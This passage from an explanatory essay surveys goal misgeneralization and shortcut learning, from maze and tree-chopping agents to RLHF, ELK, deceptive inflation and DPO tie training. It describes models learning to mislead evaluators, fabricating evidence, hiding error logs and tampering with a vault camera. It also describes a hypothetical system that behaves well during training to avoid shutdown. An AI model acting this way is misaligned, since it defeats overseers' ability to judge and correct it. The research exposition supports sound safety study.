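The chance of a tree regrowing is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, without separate training and testing. At first it was so clumsy that about ten trees were always standing, and chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared the forest in most copies of the environment and got almost no reward for a long time. It learned only after that to leave trees standing when there were few. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth to zero, the forest never recovered.

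The agent eventually learned the intended goal because it encountered the counterexamples. But it could reach them only by competently pursuing the shortcut goal, which is a poor way to learn if doing so causes permanent damage.

In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and pursuing keys earned nearly the same reward as pursuing chests. In testing, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

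Langosco and colleagues note that collecting keys did not match the intended goal perfectly even in training, because an agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing. They do not count the situations in which the two goals required different moves. Pursuing keys in such a situation probably reduced the agent's reward only slightly. Training discounted later rewards by 0.1% per step, so a ten-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by only about 1%.

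### Confounded examples in a prompt

A developer can also teach a language model a task by putting a few solved examples in its prompt. The model's weights don't change, but the examples can confound two rules just as a training set can.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gives the result. The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it asked pointless questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Both "ask for the unknown values" and "ask at least one question" fit all ten examples.

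The prompt also stated the intended rule by describing a system that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". Naming the intended feature worked well for the fine-tuned classifiers in the experiment with pairs of text features, but it was not enough here, perhaps because Gopher had learned only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report a similar case called Hindsight Neglect, which an anonymous participant submitted to their contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and the model must judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, but in the ten solved examples every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so judging by the outcome gives the same answers.

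In the final question, the two rules conflict. In one version, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, and he wins. The expected value is −47 + 0.30 = −46.70 dollars, so taking the bet was a mistake, but a model that answers based on the outcome will label it the right decision.

Small models scored near chance. In several model families, accuracy fell below chance as the models grew, presumably because the larger ones could learn the outcome rule. GPT-4 did well, and in Google's PaLM family accuracy fell and then recovered with size. All these models saw the same ten examples, so the difference must come from what they had learned before. People who checked the answers agreed with all of them, probably because they could answer from the wording of the question alone.

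Another task in the contest shows that one counterexample in a prompt may not be enough to stop a model from using a shortcut. The prompt contains nine algebra problems whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, and then a question whose answer is again 39. "Repeat the last answer" works for the second to the ninth example and fails on the tenth. Accuracy still fell as models got larger in three model families, which McKenzie and colleagues attribute to a tendency to repeat the most recent answer. In other families, larger models did better.

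### Training on the levels with the most regret

When conflicts between the shortcut and the intended goal are rare but present in training, a training method can look for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursues the shortcut goal can earn clearly less than the best possible reward. The paper proves two results about training when a share α of the levels are distinguishing.

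The first concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. Suppose rewards are scaled so that each level is worth between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the shortcut goal everywhere does as well as possible on the 1 − α ordinary levels and at worst gets nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the maximum:

$$V(\text{shortcut}) \ge V(\text{best}) - \alpha$$

Real training stops near the maximum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this is possible.

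The second result concerns *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent got. Minimax regret training looks for the agent whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it. Because an ideal agent has zero regret on every level, an agent within ε of the ideal has average regret of at most ε on any mix, including the one it meets in use. Group DRO follows the same principle but requires known groups. The regret guarantee assumes that the search finds the worst levels, that the levels met in use belong to the same space, and that the agent can see the whole level.

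The table shows why regret can be used to find counterexamples. The intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese, but the agent runs to the top left corner. The figures ignore the small disadvantage of longer paths.

| Level | Agent's reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

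A method that selects levels with low reward would collect unsolvable mazes, much as Just Train Twice collects mislabelled images. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that such a method can still lead to the wrong goal. Selecting levels by regret excludes the unsolvable mazes.

They tested two methods that work this way. The simpler one repeatedly draws new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store. The agent trains only on levels from the store. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, 10,000 draws produce about ten. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on those ten and almost none on the rest, so they stay in the store and the agent trains on them repeatedly. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, which produces many variants of each rare level.

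Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three mazes. Ordinary training used a fixed mix of levels.

| Maze | Shortcut goal | Share that ordinary training needed | Training on high-regret levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some below |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at some lower shares |
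| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Some versions worked at lower shares, one did worse than ordinary training |

These thresholds are mostly higher than the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, so a developer can't assume a share that is enough in one environment will be enough in another.

ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret did best, learning the intended goal in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But calculating regret exactly requires a program that solves each level, which is realistic only for simple games. The practical version estimates the best possible reward on a level from the highest reward the agent has got there.

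This estimate failed in the maze with keys and chests. The distinguishing levels there have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high reward by luck. The estimated best reward therefore stays low, and so does the estimated regret. The method then misses the levels it should collect, and the agent doesn't train on them enough.

If training starts with no distinguishing levels, there are none to amplify. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and it failed too. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could do this, such as moving the cheese, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal even when they started with no distinguishing levels. The level editor and the reward function supplied the missing information.

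They acknowledge that their approach needs a reward that is correct on the rare levels, and that work on spurious correlations such as Just Train Twice similarly assumes correct labels on rare examples. If the reward were wrong on those levels, the method would amplify the errors. For developers who can't create distinguishing levels, they point to research on agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert.

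### Language models and agents built on them

Shah and colleagues' last example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, so the goal of giving informative answers fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did.

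InstructGPT's informative answers to harmful questions are only a possible case of learning the wrong goal, because the labellers were told to put helpfulness first during training. If they favoured informative answers to harmful questions, their labels agreed with the shortcut, and the model learned what the feedback rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the feedback on such questions was quite noisy. Nobody has published the counts needed to tell whether the training data lacked conflicting examples, had wrong labels, or both.

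Evidence on agents built from language models is harder to sort. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that over a long task even a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many actions before anyone notices. It also notes that one possible remedy, using models to grade each step of an agent's reasoning, has succeeded mostly on mathematics, which does not show that it would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task. AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, covers the narrower question of whether hidden instructions in the input can divert them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the agent and its coin to explain goal misgeneralization.

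For a more capable agent, the conflicts could be missing for another reason. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has the wrong goal and knows that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. Throughout training, it would behave just like a system with the right goal. Adding more varied situations would then help only if the system could not tell that they were part of training. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the model's internals instead, since such a system would have to represent somewhere that its actions are not what its developers want. They add that a model might learn to deceive those methods too.

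These examples do not show how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs to produce it. The table sorts the cases by whether training contained conflicts and whether the agent could learn from them.

| Case | Shortcut goal | Conflicts in training | Regime | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run to the right-hand end | None | Complete correlation | Random coins in 2% of levels |
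| Maze with cheese | Go to the corner | None | Complete correlation | Placing the cheese in a large region |
| Maze with a yellow line | Go to anything yellow | None | Complete correlation | Nothing tried |
| Spheres with a partner | Follow the partner | None, since the partner was always right | Complete correlation | More varied partners, as a suggestion |
| Monsters and shields | Always prefer shields | Not counted; rare within 25 steps | Conflicts exist but the agent seldom reaches them | Episodes of 100 steps |
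| Chopping trees | Chop as fast as possible | Only after the agent became skilled | Conflicts exist but come late | Continued learning, if trees can grow back |
| Keys and chests | Collect every key | Not counted | Conflicts probably cost little reward | About 10% of levels with surplus keys, in a similar maze |
| Expressions in a prompt | Ask at least one question | 0 of 10 examples | Complete within the prompt | Nothing; stating the rule was not enough |
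| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its outcome | 0 of 10 examples | Complete within the prompt | Some larger models, such as GPT-4 |
| InstructGPT | Always be informative | Unknown, with noisy feedback | Unknown | Nothing tried |

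## Human approval and actual quality in feedback training

Developers of chatbots such as InstructGPT rely on people to judge answers. An evaluator typically sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot so that preferred answers become more likely than rejected ones.

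In both cases the label records which answer the evaluator approved of. The intended feature is the quality of the answer, for example whether it is correct. The shortcut is approval, meaning how good the answer looks to the kind of evaluator who supplied the labels. The two agree wherever evaluators judge well. Where evaluators make mistakes, the label matches approval rather than quality, so these training examples teach the model the shortcut.

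### Ten thousand comparisons

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons and the evaluators pick the worse answer in 500 of them because it looks better.

| Comparisons | Number | Quality rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator picked the better answer | 9,500 | Fits the label | Fits the label |
| Evaluator picked the worse answer | 500 | Contradicts the label | Fits the label |
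| Share of labels fitted | | 95% | 100% |

All 500 conflicting examples are labelled according to the shortcut, evaluator approval, so none is a counterexample to it. A model that tracks quality perfectly gets exactly these 500 wrong. If JTT started from such a model and repeated its mistakes 100 times, they would make up 50,000 of 59,500 training examples, and the quality rule would fit only 16% of the data. The final model would learn to predict what evaluators approve of. If the first model already followed approval, it would make no errors, and JTT would have no examples to repeat.

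Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same evaluators would produce 5,000 errors instead of 500. If the developer could somehow find and remove the original 500 errors, both rules would fit the remaining 9,500 labels, so the correlation would be complete. This would be an improvement because the labels would no longer favour approval, but they still wouldn't favour quality.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

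*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the same problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences to protect a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they like. But some actions make the video look good by interfering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake.

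The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the video correctly, so in some sense it already has the missing information. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They consider training the reporter on human answers, using only situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened.

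Two very different reporters can fit those answers. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal representation of the world into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
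| Obvious tampering | No | No | No | No |
| Tampering that fools people | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training set contains only the first two rows, both reporters have the same loss, much as "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in CoinRun. If it includes even one example from the last row, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the human's mistake.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside. They argue that there are many plausible ways to remove all errors from the training set, and that learning the direct translator reliably is hard even then. They also expect that a method that could learn it reliably would tolerate a few errors.

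They then look for ways to favour the direct translator without new labels. One idea is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a harmless-looking action is the first step of a tampering method. After this action, the predictor gives tampering a 49% probability and a successful defence 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know that the action matters, so they consider both events unlikely.

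When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator attributes this to either tampering or a successful defence, with equal probability. Overall, it reports a 25% probability for each but only 0.5% for both together, whereas two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and 0.5% for both together, as independence implies. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers make the two events mutually exclusive.

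But a human simulator could learn to adjust its answers until the suspicious pattern disappears. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar failure for a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A human simulator can pass by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations a person would consider possible.

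Later work has looked for the truth in a model's activations instead. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. A probe for such patterns still needs training examples, and if people label them, the probe can learn to predict people's judgements instead of the truth.

### Models that became more convincing

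*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary feedback training makes a model better at convincing people than at being right. The study used two tasks with checkable answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

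For the questions, the researchers trained one version on a reward model that imitated people judging the same kind of argument, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection. This reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

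The programming reward is an example of labels that follow the shortcut. A program that passes the two simplest tests but fails a harder one gets full reward. A correct program can't get zero, because it passes every test, including the simplest two. The training reward therefore contains no counterexamples to the shortcut.

Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten. Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed.

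| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training on the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. Wrong judgements rose by much more than approval did. If correctness stayed about the same, the evaluators must have rejected more correct answers as well.

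Programmers put slightly more effort into evaluating the trained model's programs than the untrained model's, spending 558 seconds instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator's own tests found a mistake only in the untrained model's program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on testing. When answering questions, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

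Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The misleading behaviour therefore probably came from the flawed reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits affect how far the result extends. The passages had about 5,000 tokens, roughly 3,700 words, so most evaluators couldn't have read one in three minutes, and they would probably have caught more mistakes with more time. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters. But as models take on longer tasks, evaluators will probably be unable to check everything more often.

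The researchers also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe. The method had achieved an almost perfect AUC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the models from feedback training, it did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that nobody intended.

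### What evaluators can't see

Evaluators can also be wrong because the relevant facts are hidden from them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an evaluator who sees only part of what an agent did. She forms a belief about the rest and rates the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Let s be what happened, O(s) what she sees, G(s) the true value, and B(s′ | o) the probability she gives to s′ after seeing o. Feedback training then optimises

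$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −3, a hidden failure −5 because the user doesn't find out, and no attempt 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure, she values it at −1. She therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, although it is the worst outcome. With these numbers, hiding errors stops improving the agent's rating only once she thinks at least 60% of such logs hide a failure.

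Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the agent gains by making evaluators overestimate its performance. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which an agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent might produce a long log that nobody wants to read because a suspicious evaluator would otherwise assume it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that if what an evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and the policy that looks best is not actually the best, then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

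A developer might try to correct for this by modelling what the evaluator can see. Lang and colleagues show that even a perfect model of her beliefs and unlimited comparisons can leave the true values undetermined. Any alternative value function of the form

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\,G'(s') = 0 \ \text{ for every } o$$

produces exactly the same feedback, where c is a constant and G′ has to be a sum of rewards that the environment allows. This is the argument about two worlds with the same training set again, with value functions in place of labelling rules.

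For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator believes the agent switched them off in 10% of these cases. Her feedback then determines only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted 90% and 10%. If that average is 5, both outcomes may be worth 5, but the feedback also fits a value of 4 for the ordinary installation and 14 for the one with hidden errors. An agent trained on the second pair of values would get the most reward by hiding errors every time.

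In other cases the feedback does determine the values. In four small simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because under their theory the values were still ambiguous in that test. Their method also requires specifying what evaluators believe about everything they can't see, which nobody could do for a complex task.

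### Length, flattery and other features that partly predict approval

Approval matches the evaluators' labels almost by definition, but an individual feature such as length matches them only imperfectly. Evaluators often prefer longer answers but sometimes prefer the shorter one, so length conflicts with the label in some training examples. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models exploit as shortcuts.

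Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why DPO gives weight to such features. They study a simplified model that scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. For a pair of answers, let Δφ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. If θ̃ is the change in the weights during training and β a setting that limits how far the model moves, the loss for the pair is

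$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi),$$

where σ is the logistic function. As long as the weights change only a little, training settles where

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

Take one quality feature c and one shortcut s, scaled so that their differences have an average square of 1, and let r be the average product of the two differences. The weight on the shortcut is then

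$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - r\,\mu_c}{1-r^2}.$$

In the formula, reliance on the shortcut has two sources. The first is *mean bias*, in which preferred answers have more of the shortcut on average, so μ_s is not zero. The second is *correlation leakage*, in which some of the weight that belongs to quality moves to a feature correlated with it. The two effects can cancel. With μ_c = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the shortcut gets no weight if μ_s is exactly 0.72, which happens when longer answers win only because they tend to be better. If evaluators also like length a little for its own sake and μ_s rises to 0.76, the quality weight is 0.61 and the shortcut's weight is 0.21, in units of 2/β. The shortcut's weight is about five times the 0.04 increase in μ_s because the correlation is so strong.

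More comparisons of the same kind don't remove this weight. Moya and colleagues divide the error in use into a part that shrinks as the data set grows and a part that doesn't, which comes from using the learned weights where the correlation has changed. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) similarly finds that, in recommendation systems, DPO increases the weight on a shortcut that is more common in preferred items than in rejected ones.

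Their remedy is *tie training*. The developer adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the shortcut, and chooses the "preferred" answer in each pair at random. Suppose the model scores one answer higher than the other by a margin m. Half of the random labels agree with that margin and half contradict it, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{m}),$$

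which is lowest when m is zero. The loss from being confidently wrong grows faster than the gain from being confidently right. The model can reduce its margin on these pairs only by relying less on the shortcut, since the answers don't differ in quality.

If a quarter of the training pairs in the numerical example were ties, with shortcut differences as large as those in the ordinary pairs, the shortcut's weight would fall from 0.21 to 0.08. The weight on quality would rise from 0.61 to 0.73, because quality would account for more of the preferences by itself.

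Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a small Llama language model that recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determine which hotel is better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details don't matter, but in the training data they were almost perfectly correlated with quality. One test removed this correlation and another reversed it. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

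| Training | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties in the table were near-ties whose irrelevant details differed greatly. Ties whose irrelevant details differed less helped less, with 77% on the reversed test. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, ordinary DPO's accuracy on reversed data stayed at about 25% no matter how many pairs it had. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised accuracy to about 70%.

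The hotel labels were correct by construction, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method broadly on natural preferences. They also describe finding ties at scale as an open problem, which two later papers work on. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) automatically identifies pairs that state the same fact in different styles. It also notes that cancelling the average difference in style does not stop the leakage through correlation, so the method has to limit how far training moves the model. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) assumes that a pool of ties already exists and picks those with the most influence on the shortcut, for developers who can train on only a few.

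Tie training has a serious limit when the shortcut is approval itself. An evaluator who chooses the ties will choose pairs that look equally good to her, but they may differ in quality because one answer may contain a mistake she missed. Random labels on those pairs would then teach the model to ignore quality. Shrinking the weight on approval requires pairs that are equally good but look different to ordinary evaluators, and finding them takes a better judge than the evaluators who supplied the labels.

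### Where true counterexamples can come from

A developer can get a better judge by paying experts to re-examine some comparisons without a time limit. If they check 400 of the 10,000 comparisons at random, they will find about 20 in which the evaluator picked the worse answer. Once corrected, these 20 labels are counterexamples to the approval rule. But 480 errors remain in the rest of the data, so the quality rule contradicts 480 labels and the approval rule only 20. The developer would have to repeat each corrected comparison more than 24 times for the quality rule to fit the data better.

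She can instead use the expert labels to choose between candidate models, as DivDis does, but she has to keep those labels out of ordinary training. On the 400 checked comparisons, a model that follows quality would score 100% and one that follows approval would score 95%. On the 20 that the experts corrected, the scores would be 100% and 0%.

Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones. Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend using a small amount of extremely careful data and evaluators who are likely to make different mistakes. They also suggest training several different reporters and treating an action as suspicious if any of them reports tampering, because one that reports a problem people would have missed is probably not simulating people.

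A developer can also create counterexamples by taking a correct answer, inserting an error that ordinary evaluators tend to overlook, and labeling the original as better. She knows the right label without asking anyone. As with constructed examples for probes, she should also test the result on naturally occurring mistakes.

For some tasks she can wait for the outcome, such as whether a program passes its full set of tests or a forecast turns out right. Wen and colleagues' run with true correctness as the reward is the best evidence here that such checks help, though it used answers available immediately. Many outcomes take months to appear or can't be observed at all. An agent that acts in the world may also be able to change the measurement instead of the outcome, like the system that tampers with the camera in the vault.

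*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides test data for methods of detecting this. It recommends that researchers use such cases to test any technique for controlling how models generalise, and says that they can do much of this work with current AI systems. ACE is one such technique, but choosing among its candidate concepts would still require a few cases in which the measurements and the outcome are known to differ.

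### Are approval and quality completely correlated in practice?

Evaluators make mistakes, so the correlation between approval and quality is seldom strictly complete. The practical question is whether any of the examples where the two conflict are labeled according to quality.

One argument for treating the correlation between approval and quality as complete is that a rule that predicts the typical evaluator's choice fits the labels at least as well as a rule based on quality. This is because most labels will favour the worse answer when a comparison fools most evaluators, whoever does the labelling and however many comparisons there are. If an evaluator can't see what happened, her comparisons can't reveal it. Training can also find answers that fool more people, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

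But evaluators differ in what fools them. Suppose 700 of the 10,000 comparisons would fool most people, but in 200 of them the evaluator picked the better answer anyway, which gives 200 counterexamples. Suppose also that evaluators make mistakes on 2% of the other 9,300 comparisons, picking an answer that neither is better nor looks better, which adds 186 random errors. A first model that follows approval would then get 386 labels wrong, 52% of them counterexamples, and repeating those 386 comparisons in training would push the final model towards quality. A first model that follows quality would get 686 labels wrong, none of them counterexamples.

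The developer can't tell from the labels which kind of first model she has, so she would need some expert labels even to use this method safely. She should also record each evaluator's vote separately. If she asks several people about each comparison and records only the majority's choice, she will lose most of the labels that follow quality on misleading answers.

A second argument against pessimism is that a model may learn quality even though approval fits the training data slightly better. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer questions is to translate what the predictor already represents. A model trained on a great deal of text may likewise represent correctness more simply than it represents an evaluator's blind spots. But the pretrained models that Wen and colleagues used still learned to mislead.

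It seems reasonable to treat the correlation as complete, or worse, on tasks that ordinary evaluators can't check in the time they have. On tasks they can check, such as short factual questions with a source at hand, most labels will follow quality, and the main concern is partial shortcuts such as length. A developer can find out which applies by asking experts to identify wrong answers in a sample and counting how many of those wrong answers the ordinary evaluators approved. She should repeat the count after training, because the answers will have changed.
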